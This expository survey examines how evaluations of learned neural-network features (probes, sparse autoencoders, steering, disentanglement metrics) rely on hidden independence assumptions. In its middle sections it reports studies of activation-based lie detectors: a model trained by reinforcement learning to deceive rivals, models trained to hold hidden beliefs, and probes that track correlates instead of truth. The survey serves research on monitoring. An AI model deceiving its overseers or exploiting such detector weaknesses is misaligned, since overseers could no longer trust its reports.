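# Independence Assumptions in Evaluating Learned Features

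## Features, concepts and four meanings of independence

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside neural networks. A learned feature is a number that researchers extract from a network's internal state and interpret as representing a concept a person could name, such as positive sentiment or the past tense. Evaluating a feature means checking whether it tracks that concept. The usual checks test one concept at a time, so a good score supports the interpretation only if the concept varies independently of whatever else might have produced the score. In ordinary text it often does not. For example, positive sentences are more common in some subjects than in others, so a feature that tracks the subject can score well as a measure of sentiment.

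Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, object that researchers typically judge features in isolation and "under implicit independence assumptions that may not hold in practice". These assumptions are less clear than they sound because "independent" has at least four meanings in this literature.

### From activations to features

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activation vector h. A single number in that list seldom has one clear meaning, so most work on features starts from the linear representation hypothesis. This is the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the strength of the concept corresponds to how far h extends along that direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447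 new papers using the phrase in 2025, compared with 2 in 2022. They found that a substantial share of this work invokes the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a counterexample to the hypothesis.

A concept, then, is a property of an input or output that someone can label. If researchers generated the data from the concept and so know its true value, it is a factor. A feature is the direction or coordinate that a method extracts from activations to stand for a concept, and the method is a featurizer. (Usage varies. Lee and colleagues apply "feature" to the concept itself.)

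The simplest featurizer is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations. To build one for positive sentiment, a researcher collects sentences labelled "positive" or "not positive", records the activation h for each, and fits weights w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is high for the positive sentences and low for the rest. The probe's accuracy depends on choosing the right concept. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished white pieces from black with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when distinguishing "mine" from "yours".

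A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Its encoder turns h into a longer vector of features, f = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from those features as ĥ = Vf + c, and each column of V is the direction that one feature writes back into the activation. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so that most features stay at or near zero for any given input. A common variant, the Top-K SAE, instead keeps the k largest features and sets the others to zero. The dictionaries can be large. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs with about 65,000 features on the model Gemma-2-2B. Training doesn't name the features, so researchers have to name them afterwards, for instance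 by reading the inputs that activate a feature most or by correlating its values with labels.

Steering means changing a feature inside the network and observing what changes downstream. One way is to add a fixed vector. *Line of Sight* (2025), which studies image-captioning models, takes the mean activation over images of one class, subtracts the mean over another class, and adds the difference at every image position. Another way is to encode h with an SAE, set the chosen feature to some multiple of its largest value on the training data, and decode. Because the decoder never rebuilds h perfectly, Mueller and colleagues add the reconstruction error h − ĥ back afterwards, so that any change in the output comes from the steering rather than the SAE's inaccuracy.

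### Three ways to test a feature

In a detection test, the evaluator checks whether the feature's value goes up when the concept is present. This requires labelled examples and a measure such as accuracy or correlation.

Matching is more demanding because it needs data with several known factors. The evaluator checks how well the features recover each factor. This approach is based on the theory of identifiability, which concerns when a method recovers the true factors up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. The most common score in that field is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between factors and their matched features. A less common alternative is DCI, a set of scores based on how much each feature helps to predict each factor.

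The remaining test is steering. If a feature represents positive sentiment, increasing its activation should make the output more positive. Mueller and colleagues measure this effect as the change in each concept's log-odds, using probes on the model's final layer.

Detection and matching yield correlations, which don't show whether the network uses the feature. *Line of Sight* justifies steering on the grounds that probes often find directions with no causal relevance to the model. Park and colleagues, whose 2024 formalisation Lee and colleagues review, separate the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can modify it. They unify the two under a suitable choice of inner product, but only for the model's last layer, while much steering and most SAE work happens in the middle layers.

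### Four claims behind one word

Mueller and colleagues label several concepts in their generated sentences, including positive sentiment and scientific subject matter. "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" has both. Calling these two concepts "independent" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it is about | For sentiment and science |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical independence | Two concepts in the data | Learning that a sentence is about science tells you nothing about whether it is positive. If half the sentences are positive and half are scientific, a quarter are both. |
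| Reading one concept | One feature | Rewriting a cheerful sentence about a dragon as an equally cheerful one about a laboratory leaves the sentiment feature's value where it was. |
| Changing one concept | Steering one feature | Turning up the sentiment feature makes the output more positive and no more or less scientific. |
| Additive effects (disjointness) | Steering two features | Turning up the sentiment and science features together shifts each concept by the sum of the two separate shifts. |

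Statistical independence is a property of a collection of text, and one can check it without a neural network. The other claims concern a network and a featurizer. Small examples show that one claim does not imply the next.

Suppose s is +1 for a positive sentence and −1 otherwise, t is +1 for a scientific sentence and −1 otherwise, and the two are independent fair coin tosses. Suppose also that the featurizer returns f₁ = (s + t)/√2 and f₂ = (s − t)/√2. These features preserve all the information about both concepts, since s = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and t = (f₁ − f₂)/√2. But each feature mixes the two concepts. For example, f₁ has a correlation of 0.71 with both sentiment and science. So independent concepts do not guarantee features that each represent one concept. The features f₁ and f₂ are also uncorrelated, so checking the correlation between them would not reveal the mixing. *Who Guards the Guardians?*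 (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this mixture, called a linearly entangled encoder, as one of its standard test cases. If s and t were instead independent and normally distributed with equal variance, f₁ and f₂ would be fully independent too, and no statistic of the features alone could distinguish them from s and t.

Now suppose that a feature does read a single concept. *Position* (2025), an article in favour of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, makes this the definition of an interpretable feature: its values correspond to the presence or absence of one concept. Steering it can still change two. Let the activation have just two entries, h = (s, t), and let a simplified autoencoder (no ReLU, no sparsity) compute f₁ = s and f₂ = t − s/2. Its decoder writes f₁ along the direction (1, ½) and f₂ along (0, 1). The reconstruction is exact, because

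f₁·(1, ½) + f₂·(0, 1) = (s, s/2 + t − s/2) = (s, t).

The feature f₁ reads only sentiment, but raising it by 2 while holding f₂ fixed moves the activation by (2, 1), so the topic entry shifts half as far as the sentiment entry. The encoder determines what a feature reads and the decoder determines what it writes, and accurate reconstruction does not force the two to agree. In this example f₂ would fail a reading test, but an evaluator who examines only f₁ would miss that. Even if the decoder wrote only to the sentiment entry, changing f₁ could still affect the topic, since later layers might use that entry to select the subject of the next sentence. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Mueller and colleagues found that most SAE features were sensitive to one concept but that steering them often affected several. They connect this with work by Arad and colleagues, who found that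 the features that detect a concept in the input barely overlap with those that control it in the output.

Additive effects are even weaker evidence of separation, because additivity rules out an interaction between two features but does not rule out side effects. Suppose steering the sentiment feature raises the log-odds of "positive" by 2 and of "science" by 1, and steering the science feature does the reverse. If steering both raises each by 3, the effects add exactly, yet each feature still affects the other concept. Conversely, a feature that shows no side effect when steered alone from a fixed baseline may still interact with another feature. Suppose the output's sentiment equals f₁ + f₁f₂ and both features start at zero. Steering f₂ alone leaves sentiment at 0, and setting f₁ alone to 1 raises it to 1, but setting both to 1 raises it to 2 rather than the 1 that additivity predicts.

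Work on linear representations uses another notion of independence, which applies to concepts rather than features. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) calls two concepts causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. Under a suitable inner product, such concepts correspond to approximately orthogonal directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes how this supports the ideal of steering without interference, in which moving a representation along one direction leaves its components along orthogonal directions unchanged. Orthogonality is a reasonable premise, but observing it provides little evidence of independence, because even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues raise this objection to earlier empirical claims of this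 kind.

### Where evaluations assume independent concepts

The claim that evaluations most often take for granted is the statistical one, about the data, and it can enter at three points.

Independence matters first during learning, because a featurizer learns a concept only as it occurs in the training data. If most positive sentences there are scientific, a probe for sentiment can lower its error by putting some weight on science. SAEs can also mix correlated features. In toy models with known true features, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that when two features were positively correlated, the SAE mixed a positive component of one into its version of the other. When they were negatively correlated, the component was negative, and when they were uncorrelated, the SAE did not mix them.

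For SAEs the training objective also favours independence, whatever the data look like. Minimising the loss above amounts to finding the most probable features under a prior belief about them, and with the penalty λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …) that prior is proportional to

exp(−λ|f₁|) · exp(−λ|f₂|) · …

A prior that is a product with one term per feature treats the features as statistically independent. Olshausen's *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* made this link between sparse coding and independence explicit well before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, prove that the objective also treats the features at different positions in a text as independent, although in the models they studied up to 80% of the variance of an activation was predictable from the preceding 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mencattini, Nikolaou and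 colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove the same for the patches of an image, where shuffling the patches does not change the loss. The prior only favors independence, so an SAE can still learn features that fire together when reconstruction requires them.

These two papers disagree about where the assumption originates. Lubana and colleagues trace it to the linear representation hypothesis itself. They argue that if concepts are directions that one can manipulate independently, the hypothesis implies that the data consist of independently varying parts. Mencattini and colleagues hold that the hypothesis requires only many nearly orthogonal directions, few of them active at once, and that SAE training adds the independence. The second reading looks right. Lubana and colleagues infer that concepts vary separately because one can change them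 separately, but this does not follow. For example, two lamps with separate switches do not vary separately if everyone in the house turns both on at dusk.

Independence assumptions also enter through the test data. If an evaluator scores a feature on natural text labeled only for sentiment, they can conclude that it detects sentiment only if no correlate of sentiment could have produced the same score. According to Joshi and colleagues, the standard synthetic benchmarks sample every factor independently, even though many of the theorems they are supposed to check permit dependent factors. Independence is then true by construction, but a high score is little evidence of how well a featurizer learns from correlated data. Mueller and colleagues make positive sentiment and science co-occur more often in the training data, which they draw from a set of 382,459 sentences, but test on 1,007 sentences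 in which the concepts vary independently. They also use only data without correlations between concepts to train the probes that measure the effects of steering. Otherwise, a sentiment probe could partly respond to science and register a change in sentiment whenever the subject changed.

Finally, the scoring formula itself can assume independence. Joshi and colleagues call independent factors "the implicit assumption behind most metrics", and propose as a minimum requirement that a score depend on the encoder and not on how the factors correlate. The mixed feature f₁ = (s + t)/√2 shows how a score can fail this requirement. If sentiment and science have correlation ρ, then f₁ correlates with sentiment at √((1 + ρ)/2), which is the earlier 0.71 when the concepts are independent and 0.95 when ρ = 0.8. At 0.95, an evaluator would probably accept f₁ as a sentiment feature, although it still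 weights science and sentiment equally.

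## Why a test of one concept cannot rule out its correlates

The mixed feature f₁ responds to sentiment, but a feature that does not respond to sentiment at all can also score well, as a four-cell example shows.

### A feature that reads the wrong concept

Suppose half the texts in a test set are positive, half are about science, and the two labels have correlation r. Then (1 + r)/4 of the texts are both positive and scientific. Now take a feature that detects science perfectly and reads nothing else. An evaluator who uses it to classify sentiment gets these results:

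| Text | Share of texts | Share at r = 0.8 | Classified as | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, science | (1 + r)/4 | 45% | positive | 100% |
| Positive, other subject | (1 − r)/4 | 5% | not positive | 0% |
| Not positive, science | (1 − r)/4 | 5% | positive | 0% |
| Not positive, other subject | (1 + r)/4 | 45% | not positive | 100% |

Overall accuracy is (1 + r)/2, which is 90% at r = 0.8. On a decorrelated test set, each row holds a quarter of the texts and accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing.

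A feature that detects sentiment but errs on one text in ten, whatever the subject, also scores 90% on the correlated set, so the score gives no reason to prefer one interpretation over the other. Balancing the sentiment labels doesn't help, because they are already balanced. A larger sample only estimates the same 90% more precisely. The two features differ in the middle rows of the table, where the labels for the two concepts don't match, and at r = 0.8 those rows contain only a tenth of the texts. At r = 1 they are empty, and no test on that collection could tell the features apart.

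### Why the best probe uses the correlate

One might hope that training a probe on sentiment labels would make it ignore science. Usually it won't, even with unlimited data.

Let z₁ be the strength of positive sentiment in a text and z₂ the strength of scientific content, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be r. Suppose the network's activations contain a noisy reading of each,

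x₁ = z₁ + noise and x₂ = z₂ + noise,

where the two noises are independent of everything else and have variance s. A linear probe predicts sentiment as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights that minimise the average squared error satisfy

(1 + s)w₁ + r·w₂ = 1
r·w₁ + (1 + s)w₂ = r

and solving these gives

w₁ = (1 + s − r²) / ((1 + s)² − r²)
w₂ = s·r / ((1 + s)² − r²).

The weight on science is zero only if the concepts are uncorrelated or the readings are free of noise. Otherwise x₂ helps, because it contains evidence about sentiment that the noise in x₁ obscures. The ratio w₂/w₁ rises towards r as the noise grows, so a probe relies most on the correlate when the network represents the target weakly.

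At s = 1 and r = 0.8, the weights are about 0.40 on sentiment and 0.24 on science. The table compares this probe's average squared error with that of a probe that uses only x₁, with weight 0.5. Both probes' weights stay fixed while the correlation in the test data changes.

| Correlation in the test data | Probe using both readings | Probe using sentiment only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as in training) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
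| 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

An evaluator who compares the two probes on held-out texts from the training collection will therefore choose the one that mixes the concepts, because it makes the best predictions available there. It fails elsewhere because its second weight is right for only one value of r. The reading x₁ is still in the activations when the probe fails, so a drop in accuracy does not show that the network has stopped representing sentiment. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports this pattern in probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Linear probes still performed well when trained and tested within each dataset, but the relation between activations and correctness seemed to change between datasets.

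### Probes for truth

Researchers have examined the problem most closely in probes for truth, which could serve as lie detectors if they worked. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell on the model LLaMA 30b. They trained it on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested it on a subject they had left out. When that subject was scientific facts, the probe was right 81–83% of the time, depending on the layer. When they negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%.

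Testing the probe on a subject left out of its training data did not break the correlation between "this sentence is true" and "this sentence would be true without its negation". Few of the original statements contained a negation, so the two labels were almost the same. Accuracy below 50% on negated facts suggests that the probe partly tracked the second, although Levinstein and Herrmann conclude only that it learned something that correlates with truth. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%.

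They also argue that better data can't fully solve this. Researchers can train only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and such statements tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify and present in textbooks. The argument is stronger for some correlates than for others. Researchers can use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular belief, but they can't label truths that no expert yet accepts.

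Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, avoids labels. It records a model's activations for a question answered "yes" and for the same question answered "no", and fits a probe that gives each answer a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to sum to one, and the second discourages setting both to 0.5. The hope was that few properties besides truth would fit this pattern. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions fits it. If h is 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero.

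That theorem shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see which probes training finds. They appended the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50% for CCS and two other unsupervised methods, and many of the CCS probes identified the inserted word perfectly. When the prompts instead contained a character's opinion ("Alice thinks it is positive"), the methods predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this result is also ambiguous, since the probe might only detect whether Alice's word matches the proposed answer.

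The inserted word was independent of sentiment, so correlation can't explain the banana result. The unsupervised probes had no labels to direct them to sentiment, whereas supervised probes did well in the same experiments. But independence made the failure visible. If "Banana" had followed 90% of the positive reviews and "Shed" 90% of the negative ones, a perfect banana detector would have scored 90% on sentiment.

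### When truth and its correlate never come apart

Supervised probes have the same difficulty, and it is most severe when r = 1 in the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and reverse for a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites on rival trials but the same on ally trials, so a probe fitted on ally trials could be reading either.

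Jayabahu tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through reinforcement learning to deceive rivals every time. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, while a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

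The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it.

Perfect aliasing leaves the result undetermined, not necessarily wrong. With one prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified held-out ally trials with 100% accuracy. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. No score on ally trials could have shown which probe would do well on rival trials.

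### Eight lie detectors and three correlates

Published probes show similar failures. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,916 answers from three models. The models gave some answers as a helpful assistant and others while playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, whose beliefs contradict the facts. In the basic version of the test, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting which prompt was used. A second version places both true and false answers after the same character prompt.

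They then built three datasets in which true answers score low on a suspected correlate of truth and false answers score high. The correlates are how likely the model is to give the answer, whether the character it plays believes the answer, and whether the answer follows instructions. To test the last of these, the model might be asked to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one is "[11]", which follows it. These datasets correspond to the middle rows of the four-cell table, so a probe that detects only the correlate has an AUROC near 0. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B and cover five of the eight published probes and the new one that von Klinski and colleagues propose.

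| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| 129,776 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
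| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Four of these published probes have respectable scores in the first column, but all four fall below chance on compliance. The probe with by far the most training data does worst on compliance, as the derivation above would predict, since more data from the same distribution does not remove a correlate.

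The new probe is also trained on simple statements, but its training data include questions where the system prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly, so the compliant answer is false. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to keep the probe from relying on those correlates. Its score of 0.976 on the character data is better evidence, because none of its training examples involved such characters.

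On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three correlate tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt, presumably because of a correlate that nobody had listed. This limits what any such test can establish. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which introduced the probe, had already reported a large gap between testbeds. Detectors improved with model capability when prompts told models to lie, but the performance of every detector based on activations or output probabilities dropped sharply on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

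Researchers disagree about what it means when a probe fails to transfer to other tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes trained on one task generally fail on others, and takes this as evidence against a single direction for truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one unusual type of lying had an AUROC of only about 0.28 on other types of truth, but a probe trained on all the types together worked well on each. Failure to transfer is not enough to rule out a single direction, because two probes for the same concept will have different weights if its correlates differ between their training sets.

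### Harmful requests, proficiency and medical answers

The problem also affects probes for concepts other than truth. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests. The probes clearly outperformed keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set, where they flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for a writer's language proficiency tended to detect the language and topic of the text. Their performance fell by 37.9% on data outside the training distribution.

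Some plausible correlates have little effect on a probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, confirmed that negation and a change of corpus damage truth probes, but found that changing the linguistic register left the truth direction largely intact. So an evaluator has to measure the effect of each suspected correlate.

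Using SAE features as the probe's inputs does not clearly help either. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting spurious correlations, but that simple baselines without SAEs gave similar results.

### Scoring a written description of a feature

SAEs have too many features for people to name by hand, so researchers often have language models write and grade the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a widely used procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They record where each feature is active in a sample of 10 million tokens and show 40 short active passages to an "explainer" model, which writes a description. A "scorer" model then uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. The scorer classifies whole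 passages in the version called detection, while in fuzzing it judges whether marked tokens within a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

The result depends heavily on which inactive passages serve as negatives. In the earlier collection with r = 0.8, 90% of the science-only feature's active passages are positive, so the explainer might describe the feature as "enthusiastic, positive writing". If the negatives are random inactive passages, a scorer using this wrong description correctly classifies 90% of the active passages and 90% of the inactive ones.

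If near misses (positive passages about other subjects) replace the random negatives, the scorer gets every one of them wrong, because they match the description but don't activate the feature. The average of its accuracies on active and inactive passages then falls to 45%. The correct description, "science", would score 100% with either set of negatives. Random negatives are probably even easier in a real corpus, since most passages involve neither concept.

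Random negatives are common. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses 10 randomly sampled inactive sentences per feature, and *DECODE* (2026) also samples its negatives at random. *DECODE* uses negatives because active examples alone cannot show that a description is specific to the feature. That is right, but random negatives only show that the description fits the feature better than it fits an average passage.

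At least one newer protocol includes harder cases. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests each description on 20 active passages, 10 with zero activation and 10 near misses selected by the feature's peak activation. The near misses make the test more demanding, but they don't guarantee that it includes the relevant correlate. For the science feature, passages with weak activation would tend to be slightly scientific, but the test needs positive passages with no science in them to separate science from positivity.

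Negatives can also differ from the active passages in ways unrelated to meaning. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. Each active passage was a 17-token window centred on the feature's strongest activation, so its middle token was always marked. In the negatives, the middle token was almost never marked. A rule that checked only the middle token, without using the description, scored higher than the language models used as scorers. Those models don't seem to have used this cue much, since they rarely gave the answer it suggested in the few passages where that answer was wrong (16 per scorer).

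## How correlated factors distort the standard matching metrics

Researchers developed the standard matching scores for data with uncorrelated factors, and the scores can mislead when factors correlate. This can happen even though the evaluator in a matching test knows every factor, which should make it easier than in a detection test to tell a concept from its correlates.

### Benchmarks with independent factors

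The metrics come from research on disentanglement in image models. These are typically variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. Training also pulls these numbers towards a distribution in which they are independent. Researchers hoped that each number would come to represent one factor, such as the size or position of an object. To check this, they needed images whose factors they knew, so they mostly used systematically constructed datasets. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager et al., 2021) lists the most popular ones (dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D) and notes that the factors in all of them are perfectly independent. A dataset of people built in this way would contain as many tall people with small feet as tall people with large feet.

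Kim and Mnih (2018) recognized this limitation early, in *Disentangling by Factorising*. They call a representation disentangled if changing one of its dimensions corresponds to a change in exactly one factor. They describe this definition as simplistic because it does not allow correlations among the factors, and consider it better suited to synthetic data than to most realistic datasets. They used it anyway because even the simple case was unsolved, partly for lack of a sound metric.

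Kim and Mnih wanted to replace a metric introduced with a model called the β-VAE. The evaluator encodes pairs of images that share one factor and vary randomly in the others, then averages the absolute difference in each dimension of the code across pairs. A linear classifier predicts the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. Kim and Mnih found a model that scored 100% even though it did not encode the orientation of the shapes in its images. It had a separate dimension for each of the other three factors, so the classifier could infer that the shared factor was orientation when none of those dimensions had an average difference of zero.

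Their own metric finds the dimension that varies least when a factor is fixed, and takes a majority vote on which factor each dimension represents. It has a different weakness, because it only requires that fixing a factor reduces the variance of one feature more than that of the others, which can happen even when each feature mixes the factors almost equally. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) constructed three features that each mix all three factors, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the features got a perfect score.

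These failures occur even with independent factors, but correlation adds a problem that better procedures cannot remove. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) review the field in *Measuring Disentanglement* and conclude that all the metrics assume a set of independent factors exists. In their example of a collection of fruit images, type and colour are different ideas, but a fruit's colour depends on its type, so a representation of one will contain information about the other, which will affect the scores.

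### Training on correlated images

Träuble and colleagues tested what happens when the training images break the assumption. They resampled the images so that two factors rose and fell together, such as an object's size and its azimuth (a viewing angle). σ sets how far the pair may stray from a straight line, as a share of each factor's range. The strongest correlation was σ = 0.2. For each dataset and correlation strength, they trained 180 models: six kinds of VAE, each with six settings and five random seeds per setting. These models made up 2,880 of the study's 4,260.

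Träuble and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect entanglement. If each code dimension represented one factor and the dimensions were independent, the model would generate every combination of the factors, including those that rarely occur in the data. They prove that, under mild conditions, a model with an independent prior can match the distribution of correlated data only if its code is entangled. Training a VAE on such data therefore somewhat favors a code that mixes the factors.

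They found this on Shapes3D under strong correlation. Typically, two code dimensions each encoded both size and azimuth. One followed the line along which the two factors increased together, and the other followed deviations from that line. These dimensions are roughly the sum and difference, (s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2, from the earlier made-up example.

To measure the mixing, they trained decision trees to predict each factor from the code and recorded how important each dimension was to each prediction. They discarded importances below a threshold, then raised the threshold until the two factors no longer shared a dimension, directly or through other factors. A higher final threshold means the two factors are more entangled.

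| Pair of factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
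| MPI3D: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D but modest on the other two datasets. On MPI3D, the score rises by only 0.04 from no correlation to the strongest correlation.

Träuble and colleagues computed the standard scores on correlated and on uncorrelated test images and found no clear trend with correlation strength in either case. When they restricted the scores to the two correlated factors, DCI tracked the entanglement, while the others showed a weak trend or none. They attribute the lack of a clear trend in the full scores partly to averaging. Six factors form 15 pairs, so if only one pair is correlated, variation in how well a model separates the other 14 can easily hide the entanglement.

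The entangled codes still contained both factors. A linear regression from the two mixed dimensions to the true factors, fitted on 100 labelled images, reduced the entanglement score on Shapes3D from 0.38 to 0.17. The common metrics differ in whether they measure a factor's presence or its separation from other factors.

### How to compute MCC, R² and DCI

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on identifiability from 2020 to 2025. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. Suppose there are d factors Z₁, …, Z_d and m features F₁, …, F_m, with values for n samples.

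To compute MCC, the evaluator takes the absolute correlation between every factor and every feature, pairs factors with features so that the total is as large as possible, and averages over the pairs:

MCC = (1/d) · max over pairings of Σᵢ |corr(Zᵢ, F paired with Zᵢ)|.

In this version each feature may serve only one factor. Some evaluations instead choose the best feature for each factor separately, so that the same feature can serve several:

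MCC (best feature) = (1/d) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |corr(Zᵢ, Fⱼ)|.

When factors correlate, the score depends on whether the metric lets two factors match the same feature. Suppose two factors have a correlation of 0.8, one feature equals the first factor, and another feature is pure noise. One-to-one matching pairs the second factor with the noise and gives a score of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If both factors can match the same feature, the score is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, even though the second factor has no feature of its own. With uncorrelated factors, both versions give 0.5.

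R² is based on prediction. The evaluator fits a regression that predicts each factor from all the features together and computes, preferably on held-out samples,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the factor from its mean).

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the mean. The overall score is the average R² over factors. R² does not measure whether features are separate, because a regression can undo any invertible linear mixture and score 1.

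DCI also begins with a probe for each factor, but examines which features the probe uses. Let Pᵢⱼ be the importance of feature i in predicting factor j, for example the absolute size of its weight. The evaluator then takes these steps:

1. For each feature, divide its importances by their sum, pᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ / Σₖ Pᵢₖ, to get the share that goes to each factor.
2. Compute the feature's disentanglement, Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_d pᵢⱼ. This is 1 if the feature helps predict one factor only, and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally.
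3. Average the Dᵢ, weighting each feature by its share of the total importance.

Completeness repeats the calculation for each factor across features, using logarithms to base m, and is 1 if only one feature contributes to predicting that factor. Informativeness is the accuracy of the probes, often measured by R². When researchers report a single DCI score, they usually mean disentanglement.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues give two small examples of how DCI scores features. In the first, which has two factors, one feature has importances of 1 and 0 for them, and the other has importances of 0.01 and 0.09. DCI is 0.957, even though the second feature is barely informative and partly mixed, because that feature carries only 9% of the weight in the average. In the second example, each of 11 features gives 80% of its importance to its own factor and 2% to each of the other ten. DCI is only 0.6,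 because the formula heavily penalizes having many small importances for other factors.

### Why MCC rises when the features stay the same

Joshi and colleagues study the effect of correlation by keeping the features fixed and changing only the data. Their simplest case has three factors with variance 1. Z₁ is uncorrelated with the other two, while Z₂ and Z₃ have correlation r. The features are

F₁ = Z₁, F₂ = Z₂ + eZ₃, F₃ = eZ₂ + Z₃,

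where e, between 0 and 1, is the amount of mixing. The covariance of Z₂ with F₂ is 1 + er, and the variance of F₂ is 1 + e² + 2er. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

corr(Z₂, F₂) = (1 + er) / √(1 + e² + 2er).

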